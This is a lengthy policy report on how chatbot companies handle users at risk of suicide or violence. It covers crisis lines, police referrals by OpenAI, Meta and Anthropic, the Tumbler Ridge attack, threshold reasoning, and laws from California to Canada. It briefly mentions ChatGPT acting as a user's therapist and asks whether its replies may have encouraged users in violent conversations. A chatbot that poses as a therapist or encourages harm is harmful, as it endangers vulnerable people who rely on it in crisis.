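Strong studies of crisis lines are rare. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review from 2020, found only two randomised trials. A later scoping review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, includes nine studies of phone lines, but they did not all measure the same outcome. One measured whether callers later used mental health care.

Many people also drop out between the crisis line and longer-term care. In one study covered by the 2020 review, 41.9% of callers followed up on a referral to health care within a few weeks. The rate was 77% among those already in treatment and 26% among the rest.

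These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people might reach a clinician after seeing a plain list of services. If an app showed the list to 1,000 people in crisis, 161 would try a service, on Koko's more cautious count. If half of those received a referral, as in Gould's study, and 42% followed it up, about 34 would reach longer-term care. With Koko's exercise, about 43 would. The real numbers could be quite different because the studies covered different people and services. Some people also need only the call rather than longer-term care.

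A research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026 used deaths since 1999 to project how many young Americans would have died by suicide without 988, which launched in July 2022. The actual rate over the next two and a half years was 11% below the projection and fell most in states with more answered calls, according to the Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*.

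That pattern is consistent with 988 saving lives. But states that answer more calls may also have better mental health care overall, and the projection could be wrong about what would have happened after the pandemic. Jill Harkavy-Friedman, who leads research at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told Fortune (2026) that the results were very heartening but she wanted to see others replicate them. KFF says only that 988 "may have contributed" to the improvement. Even if 988 did contribute, the study doesn't measure what a chatbot adds by displaying the number, because it compares having a national service with having none.

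### What telehealth therapists settle in advance

Therapists who see patients by video, like chatbot companies, have difficulty helping a person in danger because that person is somewhere else. These therapists prepare for this before an emergency.

At the start of each session, the therapist asks where the patient is, because a patient who has been at home for months may today be in a parked car or another state. Emergency calls usually go to dispatchers near the caller, so the therapist needs a direct number for dispatchers near the patient. The patient names an emergency contact and agrees to when the therapist may call that person. The therapist finds the nearest emergency department and the crisis services that cover the area. The therapist and patient also agree on what to do if the connection drops, including who will phone whom and what happens if nobody answers.

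Chatbots already offer a version of the emergency contact through Trusted Contact and linked accounts. They could adopt some of the other steps, but they have no clinician who knows the patient and is responsible for their care.

Confirming a location would help even with a simple handoff. As of March 2026, 988 generally routed calls by the caller's approximate location, but texts and chats by area code or zip code, according to GAO. A student who texts from a phone with her hometown area code may reach a counsellor hundreds of miles away who does not know the services near her university. The federal agency that oversees 988 plans to start routing texts by approximate location by April 2027. Until then, a chatbot could suggest that users put their current town in their first text.

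Asking for a user's location can be risky, especially with children. One practitioner interviewed by Cha and colleagues disliked a chatbot asking where a child lived, because the child might not realise how much was safe to reveal. Other practitioners wanted chatbots to suggest nearby hospitals, clinics and support groups. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 32 young Australians. Some participants suggested that the chatbot sort services by place and cost, so that users could find their own without sharing their location. This works well for choosing a clinic, but it would not give an ambulance the user's location.

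Chatbots are furthest behind crisis lines in handling conversations that break off. If a user describes a plan to die and then stops writing, the chatbot cannot detect whether they have called a helpline, fallen asleep or hurt themselves. While the user is still talking, it could ask permission to send a message later to check whether they reached anyone. Crisis centres already make follow-up calls. In an earlier study by Gould's team, 80% of the suicidal callers interviewed said the follow-up calls had stopped them from killing themselves, though that study too relied on callers' own judgement.

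Software can send a follow-up message, as Koko's did after five hours, but 59% of people did not answer it. A therapist who gets no answer can phone the patient's emergency contact, because the therapist knows the patient and they agreed on this beforehand. If a chatbot company did the same whenever a user went silent, it would frighten many families whose relative had only stopped chatting.

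## Notifying police and emergency services

A company can refer a user to police or another emergency service even if the user has not enrolled or consented. A referral can therefore help users who have never named a contact and protect people whom a user threatens. It is harder to undo than an alert to a parent or friend, because the company has no control over what officers do once they have a name and an address.

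### Danger to others and danger to oneself

OpenAI tells the police about users who may hurt other people but not, in general, about users who may hurt themselves. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets the threshold at "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Trained reviewers first assess the flagged conversation, the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They send a small number of serious cases for deeper investigation, and OpenAI refers some of those to the police. For suicide and self-harm, the same document lists helplines, alerts to parents and the trusted contact feature.

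A threat to someone else weakens the user's claim to privacy, because the person at risk has not accepted the danger and usually doesn't know about it. Threatening to kill someone can also be a crime, which the police have powers to investigate. A suicidal user, by contrast, may have a parent or friend who could help, and may be harmed by a police visit. In countries where attempting suicide is a crime, a referral could lead to prosecution.

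Teenagers may be an exception. In a guide to its safeguards, OpenAI (2025) promised to share only what "parents or emergency responders" need to keep a teenager safe, which implies that responders may sometimes hear about self-harm too.

By contrast, Meta's published total of over 19,000 referrals in 2025 is for suicide risk. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* says the company alerts emergency services when it learns of a Facebook or Instagram post suggesting "a credible risk of suicide". The process it is building for Meta AI requires an "imminent risk", which sounds stricter. A stricter test would make sense, because people who see a post might step in, while nobody else sees a conversation with Meta AI. Meta gave no launch date. It promised that employees would check every flagged chat before alerting a parent, but did not repeat the promise for calls to emergency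 services.

Anthropic's privacy policy makes no such distinction. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that the policy allows the company to share personal data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". "Any person" presumably includes the user.

| Company | If a user may hurt others | If a user may hurt themselves |
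|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Refers imminent and credible risks to police | Offers helplines; may alert a parent or trusted contact |
| Meta | Not covered in its July 2026 announcement | Refers posts on Facebook and Instagram; is building the same ability for Meta AI |
| Anthropic | Has reported at least two users to police | Offers helplines; its privacy policy would also permit a report |

The distinction between self-harm and threats to others can be hard to apply when someone talks of killing another person and then themselves, as users allegedly did in two cases that began with an OpenAI referral. Such a user may write far more about their own death than about the other person's. If reviewers then treat the conversation as a self-harm case, they may never consider telling the police about the potential victim.

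### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and employees reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* puts the number of injured at 27, though other reports give 25.

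The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the police before the company decided against it. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. She added that OpenAI had since revised its criteria and would refer the same user account to the police if it were discovered today.

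Under the revision, OpenAI's reviewers can find an imminent and credible risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, since someone planning one may never tell a chatbot these details. For example, a user might write for weeks about admiring school attackers and wanting people to remember his name, without mentioning a school, weapon or date. A reviewer might see considerable risk in these messages even though they contain no plan. Mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI judge difficult cases.

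It is unclear how "imminent" applies to this case. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so it was not imminent in June 2025 in any ordinary sense. If the new criteria would have caught the account, OpenAI must be willing to refer someone who seems dangerous but may not act for months. That could be a sensible policy, but it is broader than the published wording suggests, and it will lead to referrals of many more people who would never have attacked anyone.

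The claim that OpenAI would refer the account today is also difficult to test. The company made the claim after learning what the user went on to do, and its letter did not include the conversations. No one knows how many other banned accounts looked the same. If there were 500 a year and one owner went on to attack, referring them all would mean reporting 499 other people to the police. With eight lives at stake, that might still be right, provided that officers began with quiet enquiries, not arrests. A referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack only if the police had found enough to act on.

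According to O'Leary, OpenAI was working with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before her letter, so at least part of the revision seems to have come before the attack. She does not mention re-examining accounts that the company had already banned. Applying the new criteria to recent bans would be an obvious precaution, since reviewers have already identified those users as a concern.

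The ban had a limited effect. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account, which it then reported to the police. Closing an account takes away a tool but does nothing about the person's intentions, and it can leave the company knowing less than before. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes a newer measure that lets ChatGPT end a conversation when a user seems to be fixating on violence. This measure has the same limits, since the user may calm down or may continue somewhere else.

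OpenAI promised Canada better detection of people who return after a ban, direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses for flagging. The threshold checks may matter most, because reviewers see only what the software flags, even if their criteria are perfect.

### What happened after other referrals

In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer on 19 June 2026, after he exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. Police believe he was planning to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then take his own life. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The ministry's cybercrime unit passed the information to the state police three days before the arrest. Investigators thought he meant to kill the boy by 20 June, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT,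 що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report.

If that is correct, the referral may have saved a child's life with a day to spare. The head of the state's cybercrime police told the BBC that officers had confirmed everything the platform reported. They found unidentified substances at the man's home and signs that he was considering suicide. The man denies that he intended to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. A court released him on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and a ban on contact with his son or the boy's mother. As of the BBC's September report, prosecutors had not charged him and the police were still waiting for forensic results.

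His messages could be read as signs of a real threat or as a request for help. BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* quotes one in which he said he had offered someone money to kill him and his son. If that was true, he had already acted outside the chat. In another, he wanted to know where his desire to kill people came from, which a therapist might hear as a request for help.

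In Florida, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT plans to kill a former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May 2026. By then he was also threatening her family. Officers who checked on the woman learned that he had been harassing her by phone, text and social media, and that she had kept many screenshots. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation without a formal conviction.

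This is the clearest published example of a referral that helped. The woman was already afraid of him, and the chats gave officers a reason to visit her and compare his messages to ChatGPT with his messages to her. Because of her evidence, the case did not rest on the chats alone. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026).

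According to 박, the man threatened in March to kill her "by the end of this month", but the sheriff's office did not receive the messages until May. Neither account gives the date OpenAI contacted the FBI, so the delay may have been at the company, the bureau or both.

Anthropic made two known reports in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the first, citing The San Francisco Standard, a local news site. On a Friday in August, a user of Anthropic's chatbot Claude claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by 4 September. A spokesperson told the Standard that the process had worked as intended.

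The other report concerned a woman in Florida who allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages and a human review team reported them. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of a mass shooting, a felony. The sheriff said she later told investigators that she used AI like a diary.

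Her explanation shows how differently a user and a company can see the same conversation, though it does not show that she was harmless, since people can write real plans in diaries. She may have thought she was writing to nobody, but the law she is accused of breaking covers written threats. A referral meant to prevent harm may therefore also lead to a prosecution, even if officers find no preparation for an attack.

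Brinsa, who runs a consulting firm, complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do without explaining who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold. He does not argue that it should have kept quiet. The San Francisco case gives his complaint some support. More than three days passed between the message and the call, even though the company was assessing a threat against its own staff, which would tempt anyone to set a low threshold.

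### Counting referrals

OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". The total averages a little more than two referrals a day, for a service with over a billion weekly users.

Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not break the figure down by country or agency, or separate threats to particular people from broader plots. It also did not give the number of arrests or charges, or a total for any earlier quarter. Without an earlier total, outsiders cannot tell whether the criteria OpenAI revised around the time of Tumbler Ridge have led to more referrals.

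To support its claim of a positive difference, OpenAI linked to news reports of the Brazilian arrest and of a stalking case in South Palm Beach, which appears to be the one involving the former girlfriend. OpenAI chose these two cases from more than 200 referrals. The others may include both more lives saved and frightening police visits to people who had written a violent short story.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" but has not committed to particular figures. Its *Trust & transparency* page already gives exact totals for the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation material. The page gives no figure for referrals OpenAI made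 on its own initiative over violence.

The most useful addition to the report would be what police found after each referral. A table of referrals by country would show how often the company contacts police, but not how often it was right to. OpenAI could ask each agency whether officers located the person, whether they judged the danger real, and whether anyone got hurt. Some agencies will not answer, and the report could include how many.

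Meta reports over 19,000 referrals a year, or about 52 a day, but does not state how many people the responders found, how many were in danger, or how many went to hospital. Its total would be roughly 24 times OpenAI's if OpenAI's quarterly figure held for a year. This difference is weak evidence of which company is more willing to make referrals, because Meta's total covers suicide risk in posts, while OpenAI's covers possible violence in private conversations.

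If OpenAI adopted Meta's approach to suicide, it could make far more referrals than Meta does. If 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and OpenAI referred 1% of them, it would make 15,000 referrals a week, or 780,000 a year, about 40 times Meta's total.

### How crisis lines decide

Crisis lines have been deciding when to involve emergency services for much longer than chatbot companies have. On America's 988 line, counsellors first try to agree with the caller on a way to stay safe, such as going to a relative's house or putting something dangerous out of reach. They can send emergency services without the caller's consent if they believe the risk is imminent and less intrusive measures have failed. Staff often call this "active rescue", although responders may also come because the caller wants them to.

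The national crisis line rarely seems to notify police or emergency services. Koko told worried users that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases, but that figure dates from before 988 replaced the line's longer number, and the share may have changed since. Even 1% of the 19.1 million contacts that the GAO counted over 39 months would be about 59,000 a year.

Trans Lifeline, a helpline run by and for transgender people, does not call the police or other emergency services without the caller's consent. Some of its callers have reason to fear the police or a psychiatric ward, and might not call if a conversation could lead to a police visit. But the policy also means that a volunteer may have to stay on the phone with someone who intends to die and refuses every offer of help.

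The two policies may suit different callers, and having both gives people a choice. A person who fears the police can ring Trans Lifeline, and someone who wants a counsellor to intervene no matter what can ring 988. ChatGPT and Meta AI offer no such choice, and most people open them for reasons other than crisis support. Someone who starts a conversation about a recipe and ends up writing about death has not chosen the service for its rescue policy, and probably does not know that it has one.

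A counsellor is also better placed to decide whether to send responders than a company's reviewer, who cannot question the user. The counsellor can ask whether the person is alone, has the means to hand or would accept a call to a friend, and can often lower the danger just by talking. If 988 needs to send responders in only a tiny share of cases after such a conversation, a company that skips the conversation should not need to send them more often.

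### Harm from welfare checks and involuntary hospitalisation

A welfare check can save someone who has hurt themselves and cannot call for help, or who is alone with the means to hurt themselves. But police officers can also make the situation worse, because they may arrive armed, at night, at the home of someone who is frightened and does not know why they have come. In June 2020, a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, Canada, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a welfare check. Such deaths are rare, but police forces seldom publish how many checks they make, so the rate is hard to work out. Less serious harm is probably much more common. Officers may handcuff the person for the journey to hospital, neighbours may watch, and in the United States the person may receive an ambulance bill.

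Some checks end in involuntary hospitalisation, when a doctor keeps a patient in a psychiatric ward because they seem to be a danger to themselves or others. Natalia Emanuel and colleagues studied such hospitalisations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in 2025. Patients there see whichever doctor is on duty, and some doctors hospitalise people much more readily than others. The researchers could therefore compare similar patients who happened to see different doctors. This avoids the bias in comparing hospitalised patients with those sent home, who are usually less ill.

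The study compares patients whom one doctor would have kept in hospital and another would have released. For these patients, hospitalisation increased the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the following months, and of being charged with a violent crime. One possible reason is that people can lose their job or housing because of a hospital stay. The study does not show that hospitalisation harms patients whom every doctor would have kept, and results from one American county may not hold in places with better wards or aftercare.

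Borderline cases matter especially for chatbots. Someone who has told a friend and rung a helpline as well as writing to ChatGPT may come to a doctor's attention anyway. Referrals from a chatbot company add people whom nobody else had noticed, identified from text alone, and doctors would disagree about many of them. For such patients, the Allegheny study suggests that a company shouldn't assume admission to hospital is the safe outcome.

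### Setting the threshold

On average, sending responders prevents more deaths than it causes only if *p* × *e* is greater than *h*, where *p* is the chance that a person will die without a visit, *e* is the chance that the visit would prevent that death, and *h* is the chance that the visit itself causes a death.

Suppose that a visit could prevent half of such deaths and that one visit in 1,000 leads to a death, immediately or through what follows. Both rates are invented, and the second may be much too high. Visits would then prevent more deaths than they caused only if the person's risk of dying exceeded one in 500. In the earlier example with 12 million users, at most one in 780 of those whose conversations showed real risk would die that week, so sending police to all of them would cause more deaths than it prevented. If reviewers could pick out a group with five times that risk, about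 one in 156, the visits would prevent roughly three deaths for each one they caused.

The result depends heavily on *h*, which a company can influence. If only one in 10,000 visits by trained clinicians caused a death, the threshold would fall to one in 5,000, and visiting anybody in the original group could be worthwhile on this measure. But the measure excludes all harms short of death, including fear, lost work and lost willingness to talk, so the real threshold should be higher.

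When the danger is to other people, the same calculation includes more possible victims, which supports acting at a lower probability. The police can also do more before they confront anyone, such as checking whether the user owns a gun or warning the person under threat, as officers did in Florida when they visited the former girlfriend. An early referral is easier to defend when it leads first to a discreet enquiry.

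A company should therefore use different standards for violence and suicide. For violence, a pattern of serious threats could justify a referral even without a date or a named target. For suicide, a better test would be whether the person seems about to act or has already acted, and whether anyone else could reach them in time. If a linked parent or trusted contact has confirmed that they are with the user, there is little reason to send police.

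### Finding the user and choosing who goes

Emergency responders can't help a person they can't find. A chatbot company may have only a user's email address and IP address. An IP address often identifies the city but not the house, and it can point to the wrong country if the user hides their location. A phone number or billing address helps, but it may be out of date.

Collecting every user's precise location to prepare for rare emergencies would be very intrusive. Companies could instead let users save an address for emergencies only, as they now save a trusted contact, and ask them to confirm it if a conversation becomes serious. Someone could still maliciously enter another person's address, so the company should tell dispatchers how it obtained the location and how sure it is that the location is correct.

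Getting the information to the right agency also takes time. In the Brazilian case, it passed from OpenAI to the FBI, then to a ministry and finally to the state police. That route worked with a day to spare, but it would be far too slow for someone who intends to die the same night. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada would shorten it. Facebook had already automated the search for local emergency numbers by 2017, so the problem of finding whom to contact is partly solved.

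Many American areas have mobile crisis teams of mental health workers who go to the person, talk with them and try to avoid a hospital stay. A company could refer suicide cases to a local crisis centre instead of the police. A counsellor there could first talk with the user by phone, which the company's reviewer cannot do, and then decide whether to send a mobile crisis team, an ambulance or nobody.

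Mobile teams do not exist everywhere, may not work at night and can take longer to arrive than a patrol car. They are a poor choice if the person has a gun and has threatened others. But most suicidal users have not threatened anyone, and the police should be the last resort for them. A company with users in nearly every country would have to keep an up-to-date list of who can respond where, as ThroughLine does for helplines.

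### What to tell the police and the user

In both the Brazilian and the former-girlfriend cases, investigators appear to have received only the user's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. A company might leave out the replies to share as little as possible, but they can change the meaning of the user's messages. A message that reads like a plan may be an answer to the chatbot's question, or part of a story the user was writing with it. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) stress the importance of analysing the full context of such conversations.

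Leaving out ChatGPT's replies also keeps police from seeing whether it calmed or encouraged the user, which OpenAI has an interest in keeping private. A short summary of the danger is enough for the first emergency call. If the case becomes an investigation, officers and defence lawyers should have both sides of the relevant exchanges.

Whether to warn users before contacting the police or emergency services depends on who is in danger. Users who have threatened someone could act sooner, or go after that person, if they learn that the police are about to be told. A warning might also lead some suicidal users to act sooner, but it gives others the chance to explain that they are safe, call a friend or accept a counsellor. For suicidal users, a company could first say that it is worried enough to involve somebody, then offer a choice between a helpline and a trusted person, and contact emergency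 services only if the user accepts neither and still seems about to act. It would have to skip these steps if the user had already been hurt.

Once responders are on their way, a message telling the user who is coming and why could make their arrival less alarming. Afterwards, the company should tell the user that it made the referral and what it shared. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but a successful appeal restores only the account. If the referral was a mistake, the company could at least tell the police in writing, in case the report is still on file when an officer next looks up the user's name.

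## What the law requires of chatbot companies

As of December 2026, California and New York require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The laws in force do not require companies to tell a parent, a friend or the police. A newer California law will require some alerts to parents, and a Canadian bill would regulate how companies report on their dealings with police.

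| Law | Status in December 2026 | Show the user a helpline? | Tell a parent? | Tell the police? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force | Yes | No | No |
| New York, section 1701 | In force | Yes | No | No |
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed; probably in force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, in some cases of self-harm | Not among the duties its authors list |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | In committee, not yet law | Yes, with a human available | No | No, but a regulator would issue guidelines |
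| European Union, Digital Services Act | In force, but may not cover chatbots | No | No | Yes, for suspected crimes that threaten life |

### Helplines in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), a summary by the law firm Olshan. The law covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use ChatGPT for company as well as work, so the law probably covers it.

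The company must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a hotline, text line or similar service if they express suicidal thoughts. The company must also publish details of the protocol. These duties cover users of any age.

From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They must state how many referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The count won't show how many people contacted a crisis service, and someone who saw five notifications could be counted five times. The report may contain only the items the law lists, which don't include alerts to parents or trusted contacts, so it won't show how often companies tell a third party.

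Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's shorter law, the New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025), bars anyone from providing an AI companion without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refers the user to crisis services. It explicitly requires detection, which SB 243 only implies. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. That is about $5.5 million a year, which would be a serious penalty for a start-up but a small one for Meta.

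By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws, and a twelfth law was awaiting the governor's signature in Hawaii (Eichen and Leong, *chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, 2026). All 12 laws set a few rules for every user, typically including one about expressions of self-harm, and add protections for minors. Parental tools have become common enough in chatbot bills that *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) has a separate column for them. Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

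### California's duty to tell a parent

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. *A Victory for Children*, the California Senate's summary of the law, says a company must notify a child's parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or if it knows the child has engaged in self-harm. Families can sue if a company fails to give this notice.

The law is probably not in force yet. A California statute normally takes effect on the 1 January after the governor signs it, unless lawmakers declare it urgent. The title recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) contains no such declaration. Some duties may start later.

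Meta already alerts parents when a teenager's meaning is unclear, which goes further than a duty limited to credible and imminent threats would require. The second trigger is broader because it covers past self-harm, even if the child is in no immediate danger. A 15-year-old who tells a chatbot about harming themselves last winter might therefore set off a compulsory notice.

Finding the parent is the harder problem. OpenAI can alert only a parent who has linked an account, and linking is voluntary. The law requires companies to use a signal that places each user in an age bracket, but knowing a user's age does not give a company the parent's contact details. The authors' summary does not explain what a company must do without those details. If the duty to alert still applies, companies may have to require Californian teenagers to link their accounts with a parent's. If it does not, a company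 could avoid the duty by never asking who the parents are.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Companies could apply a time limit to everyone, but not a parental notice, since most adults would object and many have no living parent.

The law also requires parental controls and independent audits. By default, a child may use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Parents can change those limits, or block access for a child under 16.

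### Canada's Bill C-34

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), whose short title is the Safe Social Media Act, would create two statutes if passed. The duties for chatbots are in one of them, the Digital Safety Act. Secondary accounts describe the legislation in several ways, partly because of these different names. The ban on accounts for under-16s would apply to social media, not chatbots.

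Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) on 10 June 2026. MPs debated it in October and sent it to the heritage committee (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). DLA Piper expects the bill to take years to come fully into force even if Parliament passes it quickly (*An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, 2026). Ministers would first have to decide by regulation which chatbots have enough users to be covered.

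Under section 51, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service. The service must be available at that moment and let the user interact with a human being.

Section 51 of Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service. It would not require the company to send the conversation anywhere or tell a parent or friend. However, section 52 would let the government add measures by regulation, which could later include telling a third party. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* interprets section 51 differently, as requiring companies to refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP),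 the national police force.

Section 51 has stricter requirements than the American laws for making a human available, but it does not distinguish a passing thought of suicide from a plan to act on it tonight. Someone who has slowly begun to explain why they feel hopeless could have the conversation interrupted at the first mention of death. How disruptive this is depends largely on whether the chatbot may continue the conversation after giving the referral. The words "interrupt" and "in order to direct" suggest that it may, and the committee could make this explicit.

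#### What the bill would change for police referrals

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said after Tumbler Ridge that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). He wanted national rules on when companies must contact police.

The bill would require a new Digital Safety Commission to publish guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. This standard doesn't mention imminence, so the Commission could recommend reporting users whom OpenAI would not refer under its own published threshold. But the bill wouldn't require companies to follow the guidelines, which wouldn't cover users who are a danger only to themselves.

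Companies would also have to tell the Commission what criteria, "if any", they use for police referrals, and how many referrals they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The required information does not include what the police found. Companies would publish most of this information in a digital safety plan, but would leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm a criminal investigation. Canadians would regularly get figures that OpenAI has so far released only voluntarily.

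For most breaches, the maximum penalty would be $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. A company with $10 billion in global revenue could face a $300 million penalty, far more than New York could collect in a year.

The European Union already has a reporting duty closer to what Eby wanted. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. A chatbot that saves conversations might count as a hosting service because it stores information at its users' request, but the drafters had websites and social media in mind. Because the duty concerns crimes, it would not normally apply to a user who is suicidal but not threatening anyone else.

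### The therapist's duty to protect

American therapists have had a similar duty since the 1970s. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a University of California hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her two months later.

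In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they recognise that a patient poses a serious danger to that person, or should have recognised it by the standards of their profession. Depending on the case, the therapist may need to warn the victim, call the police or take some other step.

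California later narrowed this duty by statute. A psychotherapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The psychotherapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Other states have their own versions, some of which allow a warning without requiring one.

The duty to warn in *Tarasoff* concerns danger to other people. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend that duty to a psychiatrist who had not warned a patient's parents before the patient died by suicide. Therapists still have a separate duty to give suicidal patients competent care. Ten years later, in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, the state's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional.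 A chatbot company defending a suicide case in California could cite both decisions.

#### Whether to extend it to chatbot companies

The best reason to extend *Tarasoff* to chatbot companies is that a company may know as much about a threat as a therapist would. If a user names a former girlfriend and describes how he will kill her, and a trained employee reads this and believes it, she needs a warning as much as if he had told a therapist. The company can usually contact the police in minutes. A company also has a weaker claim to be a bystander if its product acts as a confidant, as ChatGPT did when it played Sophie Rottenberg's therapist.

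A therapist has met the patient and can ask another question, but a company's reviewer has only text. The legal test for therapists also depends on what a competent therapist should have noticed, and chat reviewers have no profession to set a comparable standard. Without one, a jury that knows a killing followed may find that the signs were obvious. A company worried about such verdicts would report many more harmless people.

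The "should have recognised" part of the test is especially hard to apply to a company with so many users. A therapist may have 30 patients, while OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, and its software inevitably misses some threats. If OpenAI were liable for every conversation it should have flagged, it would become something like an insurer against violence by its users.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The duty could begin only when a human reviewer has concluded that a user seriously threatens an identifiable person, and the company would satisfy it by promptly reporting the threat to the police. This rule would have covered the Florida stalking case but might not have covered Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI says it found no credible and imminent planning in June 2025. The case for compulsory police reports is much weaker for suicide, because welfare checks can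 do harm.

### If looking creates liability

Any duty based on what reviewers know gives companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers. OpenAI's employees read the messages from the Tumbler Ridge account and discussed calling the police, so critics can ask why the company did not. A company whose employees had not read the messages would have had less to explain.

Internet companies faced this problem in 1995, when a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated its message boards. A competitor that moderated nothing had earlier escaped liability. In response, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act the next year so that companies could moderate without becoming liable for everything they missed. Section 230 protects services that remove offensive material in good faith.

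Legislators could do something similar for escalation by protecting a company that follows a published process and makes a reasonable decision, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. California's statute for therapists already partly works this way. The protection should not cover a company that finds a grave threat and ignores its own rules.

Chatbot companies increasingly have a legal duty to detect users' suicidal statements. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect them, and companies cannot meet California's referral duty without recognising them. Bill C-34 would not require companies to search for "harmful content", but its definition of that term does not include a user's own suicidal thoughts. A chatbot would still have to recognise those in order to interrupt the conversation. All three allow software to do the detecting, so none of them settles how much of users' conversations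 a company's employees should read.

### What plaintiffs have asked courts to order

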